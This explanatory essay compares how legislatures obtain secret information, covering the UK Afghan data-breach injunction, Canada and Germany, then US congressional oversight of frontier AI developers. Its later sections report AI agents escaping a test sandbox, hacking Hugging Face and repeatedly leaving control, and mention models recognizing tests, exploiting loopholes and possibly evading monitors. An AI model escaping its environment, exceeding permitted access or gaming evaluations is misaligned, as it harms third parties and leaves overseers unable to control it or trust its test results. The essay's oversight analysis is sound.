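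The Court of Appeal restored the order on 26 July 2024, three weeks after Labour won a general election, because it feared that publicity would make it virtually certain that the Taliban would get the list. Healey, now defence secretary, kept the scheme running and in January 2025 asked Paul Rimmer, a retired official, to review the danger. Rimmer concluded that the Taliban already had plenty of data about former officials and were unlikely to target anyone merely for being on the list. Chamberlain lifted the order at noon on 15 July 2025. MPs first heard of the scheme that day, when Healey told the Commons about it and announced that he was closing it.

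### What the secrecy cost

The ministry estimates that the scheme will cost about £850 million for 7,355 people, and it had spent about £400 million of that by July 2025. The estimate excludes any compensation and at least £2.5 million in legal costs. The National Audit Office could not confirm the estimate because the ministry had not recorded the scheme's costs separately. The ministry said it had avoided doing so to comply with the super-injunction, but later acknowledged that it could have recorded them separately, according to a summary of the Public Accounts Committee's *Afghanistan Response Route* (2025).

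The ministry's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. It puts the average cost at £128,000 per person, which for 7,355 people comes to about £940 million. The gap of £90 million may have an innocent explanation, such as an assumption that some people will never travel. But auditors who had known about the scheme could have asked about it while ministers were still deciding how many people to bring. (A figure of £7 billion that appeared in the press was an old estimate for all the Afghan schemes together.)

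James Cartlidge, a defence minister when the leak came to light, told the Commons that the government's priority had been preventing an official's mistake from leading to torture or murder. Ministers did not then have the six months that Rimmer later had to study the risk. The Defence Committee's *Afghan allies left in danger by years of delay*, which summarizes its report of July 2026, accepts that a short period of secrecy may have been justified but finds that the secrecy lasted far too long. AfghanEvac's *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026) says that the committee also heard evidence that the Taliban were still targeting Afghans linked to Britain, and that it declined to treat Rimmer's review as conclusive. The government's original fear may therefore have been reasonable.

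Even so, that fear was a poor reason for keeping the leak from Parliament's watchdogs. The Public Accounts Committee points out that the ministry could have told the committee's chair and the head of the National Audit Office in confidence. Eight media organizations had received the order by the time it ended. Telling two more people, both used to handling sensitive matters, would have added very little risk.

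The case also shows the risk of relying on judges. Chamberlain was independent and sceptical, and security-cleared lawyers challenged the ministry's case in closed hearings. But the courts still depended heavily on the ministry's assessment of what the Taliban would do, and the order ended only when a review commissioned by the government changed that assessment. Chamberlain left it to others to consider whether courts are right to give such assessments so much weight.

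The Defence Committee wants published rules for any future order of this kind, including regular reviews and a minimum that Parliament must be told. The UK Defence Journal reports that the committee also asked how ministers can be held to account for secret decisions that become public only after they have left office. The ministry told Markson that it was learning the lessons and welcomed scrutiny (*MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find*, 2026).

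### Canada: the Speaker's ruling

Canadian troops in Afghanistan handed their prisoners to the Afghan authorities. In November 2009 a diplomat, Richard Colvin, told a parliamentary committee that Afghan jailers had probably tortured all of these prisoners. On 10 December the House of Commons voted 145 to 143 to order the government to produce the uncensored documents. Stephen Harper's Conservative minority government refused, citing national security. At the end of the month Harper had Parliament suspended until March.

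On 27 April 2010 the Speaker, Peter Milliken, ruled that the House's power to order documents had no exception for national security. The government could argue that disclosure would do harm, but the House would decide. Milliken gave the parties two weeks to find a way to read the papers without exposing real secrets. If they failed, the government would face a contempt vote and probably lose it.

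Three of the four parties signed an agreement in June. A few MPs, sworn to secrecy, would read the documents and pick out the relevant ones. Three retired judges would decide how much the public could see, and the government could not overrule them. The New Democrats refused to take part, partly because the agreement let the government withhold some cabinet papers and legal advice from the MPs.

The agreement did not outlast the minority government. In March 2011 the House found Harper's government in contempt in a separate dispute, mainly over the cost of its crime bills, and then brought it down. Harper won a majority in the May election, which left the opposition without the votes to demand the documents. On 22 June the government released about 4,000 of an estimated 40,000 pages and ended the process.

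Canada used the method again. In 2021 the House ordered papers about two scientists dismissed from a high-security laboratory in Winnipeg, and Justin Trudeau's minority government took the Speaker to court to avoid producing them. The government eventually accepted review by a group of MPs and a panel of former judges, and in February 2024 it published about 600 pages. The MPs concluded that most of the deletions had protected the public health agency from embarrassment rather than the country from harm.

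### Germany: reasons that a court can check

The German constitution requires the Bundestag to set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one, much as Max Weber urged in 1918. The committee can ask for government files, and if ministers refuse, the opposition can challenge the refusal in the Federal Constitutional Court.

Since 1984 the court has recognized a protected core of executive decision-making. It mainly covers ministers' discussions before they decide, because a parliament that could read them would be taking part in governing. The protection weakens once the decision is made, and a request carries more weight if the committee making it is investigating possible lawbreaking. The court also held that the government and the Bundestag share responsibility for the welfare of the state, so a minister cannot normally refuse the Bundestag a file just because it is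 secret, if the Bundestag can keep it secret.

In 2009 the court added that ministers must give specific reasons for a refusal. The government had withheld papers and limited testimony in a committee's investigation of what German intelligence had done in America's "war on terror", and the court ruled that citing security in general terms was not enough. If the invented interceptor missile were German, the minister's two-sentence letter would almost certainly fail this test. But the committee had already finished its report when the court published its decision.

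The government won the next major case, which concerned search terms that the American National Security Agency had supplied to Germany's foreign intelligence service. The service had used them to search intercepted communications, and some were aimed at European governments and companies. A committee of inquiry asked for the list of terms. The government refused because the Americans had not consented, and appointed a retired federal judge, Kurt Graulich, to study about 40,000 rejected terms and report to the committee. The opposition sued, objecting that the government had chosen its own examiner. On 13 October 2016 the court held that the committee's right to evidence covered the list, but that the risk to cooperation between intelligence services outweighed that right. A foreign partner can thus strengthen a government's case for secrecy even in a country where parliament has strong rights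 to information.

The German government must give the Bundestag basic information about a military deployment when it asks for approval, so the Bundestag does not have to challenge a refusal to get it. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the Bundestag must approve armed deployments abroad, in advance unless there is an emergency. Under a 2005 law, the government's request must state the mission, the area, the maximum number of troops, the expected duration and the cost. American legislators were still trying to get a detailed breakdown of the Iran war's costs months after it began.

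The governing majority in the Bundestag approves nearly every request to deploy troops, but its consent does not guarantee honest reports afterwards. In September 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan called in an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, killing dozens of civilians. The defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, at first insisted that only Taliban had died. He resigned from the government in November, after a newspaper revealed that the military had known of civilian deaths. The defence committee then became a committee of inquiry, a step that a quarter of its members can require.

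### Why some legislators would rather not know

Germany's defence committee is unusual in having access to secrets, which many of the defence committees that Auerswald, Lagassé and Saideman compared do not have. In parliaments on the British model, governments tend to treat access as a favour. The British government has considered a parliamentary committee for sensitive defence spending, but the Public Accounts Committee complained in November 2025 that the idea was moving "far too slowly".

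Lagassé and Saideman found that some Canadian legislators don't want access because it would turn them from loud critics into monitors who must keep quiet. Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, declined secret briefings on foreign interference, saying they would stop him from speaking freely. Access did restrict Healey, who knew about one of the ministry's worst failures from December 2023 until the election but could not use it against the government in public.

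Voters cannot tell a legislator who is keeping a secret from one who is doing nothing, so it makes political sense for legislators not to read secret files. But a critic who has not read them cannot tell when a minister's claim of secrecy is false. An arrangement like Canada's gives members more reason to read the files, because a member who finds something important can ask the judges to release it.

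### What makes the difference

| Procedure | Who rules on the claim of secrecy | Who can start it |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing before a British committee | The minister | A majority of the committee |
| Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee | Ministers, and the prime minister for publication | A majority of the committee |
| British order for papers | The House of Commons | A majority of the House |
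| Canada's 2010 agreement | Three retired judges, for publication | A majority of the House |
| German committee of inquiry | The government, then the Constitutional Court | A quarter of the Bundestag |

The last column probably matters most. In Britain in 2018 and in both Canadian disputes, the House forced disclosure from a government without a majority of its own, and the Afghan detainee inquiry ended as soon as the government won one. A right that belongs to a minority can survive such an election. But even a quarter can be too high a threshold. After Germany's 2013 election, the opposition held only 127 of the 631 seats, short of the 158 it needed, and could use the right only because the governing parties agreed to lower the threshold to 120 for that term.

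A neutral judge helps too, but how much depends on the question. Canada's retired judges could read a document and judge whether it was actually secret or just embarrassing. The English judges had to rely on the ministry to predict what the Taliban would do with a list. A judge in that position needs an expert who does not work for the government, and the secrecy claim needs a date on which it lapses unless someone proves it again.

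## What can a legislature require of an AI developer?

The British ministry had the facts about the Afghan leak in its own files, but a government may not have the facts about the most powerful AI models. The private companies that train these models, called frontier AI developers, also test them and use them internally, and they decide how much to tell ministers and legislators. A legislature that wants to oversee a frontier developer has to get information from the company or from an executive agency that the company reports to.

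### What legislators would need to know

Most of the relevant information comes from training runs and safety evaluations. A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data. A safety evaluation tests whether the model has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, or behaves in harmful ways, such as deceiving the people who supervise it. The logs in the table are step-by-step records of what a model did.

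| What a committee would need | Who holds it | What developers usually publish |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used | The developer, and any company that rents it chips | Rarely a figure, so outsiders estimate it |
| When the run began | The same companies | Almost nothing before release |
| Abilities found during training | The developer | Selected scores, at release |
| Full test results and logs | The developer, and outside testers for their own tests | Summaries |
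| Internal deployment | The developer | Scattered remarks |
| Incidents | The developer, anyone harmed, and agencies that receive reports | Cases it chooses to describe, or that others have noticed |
| Overruled warnings | Staff, managers and the board | Almost nothing |

Developers publish most of their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. An accurate score can still mislead. If a model breaks into a test network in 20% of attempts, an attacker who can try ten times, with the same chance each time, has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A legislator judging the risk would need the full results, including the number of attempts and the safeguards in place.

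The logs matter because models can behave differently during testing. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognize tests and exploit loopholes in them. A model may score low for dangerous abilities because it is harmless or because it recognized the test, and a committee could not tell which from the score alone.

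Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Developers increasingly use their models to build the next ones, so a flawed model could corrupt its successor's training data before anyone outside the company had heard of either. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collects what companies have already revealed. Anthropic has said it set aside 24 hours to test its Mythos Preview model before using it widely inside the company, and that the model made staff about four times as productive on average. OpenAI has said its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug a training run.

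Charnock and colleagues propose fifteen questions for developers and would prioritise four. To answer those four, a developer would state which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models differ in ability from its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews.

The questions suit a regulator assessing risk better than a legislature deciding who was responsible. None of them covers whether someone warned against a deployment and was overruled. A committee investigating an accident would want to know that as much as it would want the chief engineer's memo on the interceptor missile.

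Disclosure also has risks. News that one developer had moved more computing power to internal research could push its rivals to do the same, and a detailed account of a monitoring system could help an attacker or the model itself evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that developers publish summaries and give the details privately to regulators and independent evaluators. They also cite a warning from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely, which would leave them with less evidence to disclose.

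### What a subpoena can reach

Congress can subpoena private people and companies, and an AI developer has no executive privilege. *McGrain v. Daugherty*, the 1927 case that confirmed Congress's power of inquiry, concerned a subpoena to a banker. A developer normally can't sue the committee to block a subpoena, because the Supreme Court held in 1975 that the Speech or Debate Clause protects committees from such suits.

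The committee needs a proper purpose. In 1954, John Watkins, a trade union organizer, answered the House Un-American Activities Committee's questions about himself but refused to identify people he believed had left the communist movement. The Supreme Court overturned his contempt conviction in *Watkins v. United States* (1957) because the committee had not made clear how its questions related to its inquiry. The Court added that Congress has no power "to expose for the sake of exposure". Questions about a training run should easily pass this test while Congress is considering AI bills, but a demand for an engineer's private messages about politics probably would not.

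A developer may also object that the documents contain trade secrets, but no general rule exempts these from a congressional subpoena. The company can ask the committee to keep them confidential, although *120th Congress* (2026), a client memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, warns that companies generally have no recourse if the documents become public anyway. In 2010 a lawyer complained that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had created, was about to publish confidential Citigroup documents despite repeated assurances that it would use them only to draft its report. Developers therefore have an honest reason to resist, though a committee could reduce the risk of disclosure by reading the most sensitive files at the company's offices.

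It is less clear whether Congress can demand confidential legal advice. Congress holds that attorney-client privilege binds only courts, but the Supreme Court remarked in *Mazars* that people who receive congressional subpoenas have long been understood to keep that privilege. The Court did not need the remark to decide the case, so the question is still open. A developer therefore has a reason to let outside lawyers run its investigation of an accident, much as presidents have a reason to move sensitive work into the White House. But telling a lawyer facts does not make them confidential, so the committee could still demand the logs.

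Security concerns affect how a committee receives information more than whether it receives it. If the government has classified part of an evaluation, such as a test of whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon, the developer can't give that part to congressional staff who lack clearances. The developer has no legal right to withhold unclassified details solely because disclosing them could be dangerous.

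Private contracts are the weakest grounds for withholding information from a committee. A confidentiality agreement does not override a subpoena, and if a contract lets a company release a customer's documents only under legal compulsion, the company can ask the committee to subpoena them.

Federal contracts could create more obstacles for a legislature. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. President Donald Trump's November 2026 order on contractors' dealings with Congress applies to work under these contracts and can extend the president's privilege to some of a developer's files. The order should not normally cover the logs of a developer's own training runs.

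If a developer still refuses, criminal contempt is unlikely to help. According to a 2023 count cited by Sullivan & Cromwell, the House had held ten people in criminal contempt since 2008, and the Justice Department had sought to indict only two. But the Senate can enforce a subpoena more easily against a company than against a cabinet secretary, because a 1978 law lets it sue private parties who refuse to comply, but not officials who refuse on the executive's behalf.

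In March 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue Carl Ferrer to enforce a subpoena. Ferrer was the head of Backpage, an advertising website that a subcommittee was investigating over sex trafficking. A judge ordered him to comply that August, ten months after the subpoena, and Backpage handed over more than a million pages. That was far quicker than the Fast and Furious case, but ten months is still a long time in AI development.

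A committee also has to know what to ask for. Federal agencies must send Congress many regular reports, but a company has to report to a legislature only if a law requires it. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers to tell the Commerce Department about very large training runs, including planned ones, and about their safety test results. These reports did not go to Congress, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

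### The laws in force

Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Developers' main reporting duties come from California, New York and the European Union.

| Law | Who receives the confidential reports | What legislators see |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Published documents, and from 2027 a yearly summary of incidents |
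| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Published documents, including the office's yearly reports |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive | What the Commission decides to share |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of the risks from their internal use of models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.

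California's public records law does not cover these reports. The office may send incident reports to the legislature, but it must first consider trade secrets and security. The only document it must send to legislators is a yearly report that combines the incidents and omits the companies' names.

State legislators can read AI developers' published safety frameworks, but these commit the developers to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. In many frameworks, the company says only that it "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, so nobody can show that it broke its word. A company with a low score is not necessarily careless, since it may do more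 than it promises.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. The fine is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company that meets the $500 million threshold. It may encourage developers to write vague frameworks, because precise commitments are easier to violate.

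When a developer overrules a warning, outsiders will probably learn of it only if an employee reports it. SB 53 protects certain employees who take a safety concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act, but its list of recipients does not include state legislators.

New York's RAISE Act, most of which takes effect in January 2027, creates similar duties. Developers must send the new office confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits from 2028.

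The European Union asks for the most information. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will need more than 10²⁵ operations to train, so the Commission can find out about a training run before it ends. That threshold is a tenth of the American one. The AI Office can also demand documents that state the computing power and training time. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign report on how they have used a model, including to build or test other models, and must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

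Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market. But The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) notes that the AI Office publishes nothing, so outsiders don't know whether it has used these powers.

The European Parliament can question commissioners but cannot force a company to testify. In February 2024, after Amazon executives had declined to attend hearings about working conditions, Parliament withdrew the entry passes of the company's lobbyists, about the harshest penalty it could impose.

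The EU's rules may also fail to cover models that a developer never sells. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says the model behind the July 2026 break-in at another AI company was internal and never on the EU market, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident.

### Bills in Congress

The bill closest to SB 53 is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would create an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department, to whom developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Every three months, large developers would also have to send the under secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Developers would have to publish a report with each new model that covers their risk assessments, but they would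 not have to disclose when training began or how much computing power they used for it.

Under the bill, only staff with "a specific need to know" could see the confidential reports. From 2028, Congress would receive a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents, excluding anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity or national security. If the report counted three incidents, Congress could not tell from it whether three companies had one each or one company had all three, though it would want to respond very differently in each case.

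The bill would give state attorneys general easier access to incident reports and quarterly summaries than it would give Congress. Any attorney general could opt in to receive them, while the House committee that handled the bill would have to ask for them. However, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that Congress would receive a copy of each order by the commerce secretary suspending or restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, along with reports twice a year on how the secretary uses this power.

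None of this is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the AI bills could be combined for a floor vote in December. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures about AI systems that help to build new models. Any bill not passed by 3 January lapses with the old Congress, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

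Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, and it was still in committee in early September. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would require developers to maintain ways to shut down their advanced systems. The Next Web adds that the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain incidents. Both describe a bill that is more about stopping models than informing legislators.

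A proposal by Democrat Pramila Jayapal, so far only an outline, would give Congress much more power over AI developers. AI companies would need a federal charter, renewed every ten years, and those valued at $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval. Congress could then withhold a charter until it got answers, as the Senate can withhold confirmation of a nominee.

Congress could also weaken state legislators' existing oversight of AI developers. The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. If it displaced SB 53's reporting rules, California's legislators could lose their yearly incident report and would have no federal report addressed to them in its place. On 19 November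 Trahan released an outline that would preserve stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Earlier attempts to override state AI laws also failed to produce a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat some of these laws as invalid. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC disputes the commission's authority to do so.

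Pressure from the executive may still work without a statute. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and xAI.

### Promises at the White House

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino (2026) describes the commitment as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation.

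The companies promised four layers of checks. They will monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, appoint an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, and bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of each company's board will receive reports from the other three layers. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the agreement, and none of the quoted passages requires a company to tell Congress anything. But the agreement says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

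The accord could still help a committee. If the companies keep their promise, each will have written reports on whether its controls work, and the committee can subpoena them by name. A developer that ignores the promise will have to admit that it has no such reports.

Government testing agreements leave a similar gap. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give a Commerce Department institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The department's announcement mentioned no reports to Congress. Charnock and colleagues describe how American and British government testers found ways around both companies' safeguards, including unreleased ones, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. Legislators learn about such results when the developer or the agency chooses to publish them.

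### The second barrier

Legislators who rely on an executive agency for information about developers face two barriers. The developer decides what to report, within the limits of the law, and the agency then decides what to pass on. Suppose a developer has ten serious incidents in a year and reports eight to the agency, which gives Congress the details of four. Congress can't tell whether the company or the agency withheld the rest.

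An agency has some good reasons to withhold information from a legislative committee. Developers may tell the agency less, particularly in voluntary tests, if they expect the committee to publish what they say. But an agency may also withhold information because it approved a model that later caused trouble, or because the president it works for has taken a public position on the danger. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". An administration with that view has a political reason to withhold alarming reports from a committee.

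The agency could then refuse on the usual grounds, by classifying a report, saying that it belongs to an open investigation, or treating its own analysis of the report as protected deliberation. The FRONTIER Act would also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act the independent assessments that the largest developers must obtain. The agency could use that exemption to withhold the assessments from journalists but not from Congress, because the Freedom of Information Act expressly gives no authority to withhold information from Congress. In practice, a committee would still have to bargain with the agency for the documents.

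A committee can avoid the second barrier by going directly to the developer. A company that sends a quarterly summary to California or a model report to the AI Office presumably keeps a copy, and sending the document to a regulator does not normally protect that copy from a congressional subpoena. Reporting laws therefore help Congress even when they don't mention it, because committees can learn from them which documents should exist. The developer can still write as little as the law allows, and outsiders will find it hard to check what it writes. Charnock and colleagues admit this weakness in their proposal, although they think developers have little incentive to mislead.

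Congress could also add a clause to the law that sends the confidential reports to a congressional committee at the same time as the agency. The FRONTIER Act already lets state attorneys general receive these reports, and Congress gave its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy a similar right in 1946. More readers would increase the risk of a leak, so the committee would need a secure room and a few technically trained staff. It would also need to read the reports promptly, since a quarterly summary can arrive three months after a developer starts using a model.

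Congress has not settled which committee would do this work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker of the House in January, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their authority. Without a decision, several committees could share the subject while each waits for another to pay for the expertise, as in Gailmard's model. More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate the causes of AI failures and inform Congress's response. The caucus has no subpoena power, so it will depend on what its contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies are willing to say.

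## What did Congress learn about the OpenAI incident of July 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could break into computer systems. Hundreds of the agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Members of Congress from both parties asked OpenAI for an explanation, mostly in letters that it had no legal duty to answer.

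OpenAI had been willing to brief Congress before the incident. In April, it and Anthropic each gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee a classified briefing on their new models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The subjects included the danger to critical infrastructure and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models. The warnings were useful, but a developer has little reason to avoid these subjects. Axios mentions no discussion of whether the companies' own test environments were secure.

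### Twenty-three questions

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and said it suspected an AI agent. OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had not noticed the attack until well after it ended, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

The first request from a congressional subcommittee came on 31 July, when Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), included no deadline or list of questions. A briefing can be quick and frank, but it usually leaves no public record, so other members cannot easily check later what the company said.

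Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, and 28 other House Democrats sent OpenAI a more demanding request on 10 August, with 23 questions, many in several parts, and a call to publish the logs of the incident. They asked when the agents had first reached the internet, whether anyone had warned the company, and how often its models had exceeded their permitted limits in the past year, and they set a deadline of 24 August. Also on 10 August, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) urged Speaker Mike Johnson, whose majority alone could schedule hearings, to hold them and have the heads of the largest AI companies answer under oath.

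OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. It told the members that its engineers were building automated ways to shut down AI systems, but it did not provide the logs, The Next Web reported. It also referred them to material already public, including a conference presentation, its own blog post and a report by two outside groups, METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research.

In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) called OpenAI's reply insufficient and listed nine matters it left unanswered. OpenAI had mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote but did not describe them or say how many there were. It also did not say how it had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework (the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities), what happened to the passwords and data the agents took, or whether it had told any government agency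 about the attack.

Casar's main complaint was about the logs. Without them, members could only compare one summary with another. A committee's own experts could use the logs to check OpenAI's timeline and look for events the company had missed or left out.

Rep. Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic about three incidents in which its models left a test environment and hacked other organizations. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) states that Anthropic also withheld its logs and failed to fully answer most of his questions.

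### Two senators and a hearing

On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported that he gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over documents. The requested documents included source code, internal communications, logs and the company's agreements with its outside investigators, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

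Hawley called OpenAI "reckless" for letting the tests continue after it saw signs of trouble. Much of his evidence came from reports that OpenAI had published or allowed. He also objected that OpenAI had redacted important details. If a company's own disclosures become the main evidence against it, the next developer has a reason to publish less. This is one argument for requiring every developer to disclose the same things.

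Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote separately on the same day about what outside researchers had discovered since. They had found nearly 20,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left on an abandoned German website, and they suggested that OpenAI had known about the posts by June. Blumenthal asked when the company had found out, why it had not disclosed the posts, and whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. He wanted answers by 24 September.

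Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, the day before the deadline he had set. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) quotes one witness, METR president Chris Painter, who urged companies and the government to publish more about AI incidents and how well safeguards work. Painter was probably as well informed as any outsider, but METR knew about OpenAI's internal workings mainly from what the company had let METR's researchers examine. Hawley spent much of the hearing arguing that developers should pay for the harm their products cause. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

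### The dismissed researchers

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It had reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared and why that justified dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

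OpenAI has said it dismissed the researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Both statements could be true if the rules cover more than confidential information, such as how employees may communicate with outsiders. The dismissals could still discourage other employees from talking to safety groups. California's SB 53 would probably not protect those who do, because it does not list outside research groups among the recipients for safety concerns.

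The letter also returned to a question Casar had asked in August, whether anyone had warned OpenAI. The New York Times had reported that, months before the attack, two employees told executives the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly to ship the models on time. OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned these warnings.

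Another employee's account had already reached Congress through the press. In September Blumenthal quoted the employee, who had told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI, by contrast, publicly described the attack as a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

The House Democrats asked for answers by 13 November. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its pause on training and testing its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. It is unclear whether OpenAI has answered that letter or those from Hawley and Blumenthal.

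### What subpoenas obtained

State attorneys general can issue subpoenas in their own investigations, so they did not have to rely on OpenAI's voluntary cooperation. Fifteen states jointly demanded more transparency from the company in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August in its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

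California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). A spokesperson told CBS News that OpenAI looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). On 16 November, Bonta sued under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The state's frontier AI law had not required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

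The lawsuit made public a number Casar had failed to get. California Attorney General Bonta states in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by then, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If both figures count the same kind of event, Congress and the public had heard about no more than a third of them. An agent can escape a test without breaking into anything, so the larger figure is not a count of successful attacks.

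Bonta got far less detail about the incidents. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The complaint doesn't say whether OpenAI disclosed the total because of a subpoena or in talks with investigators. Even so, OpenAI gave an office that could sue it a figure that it had not given to members of Congress who could only write letters.

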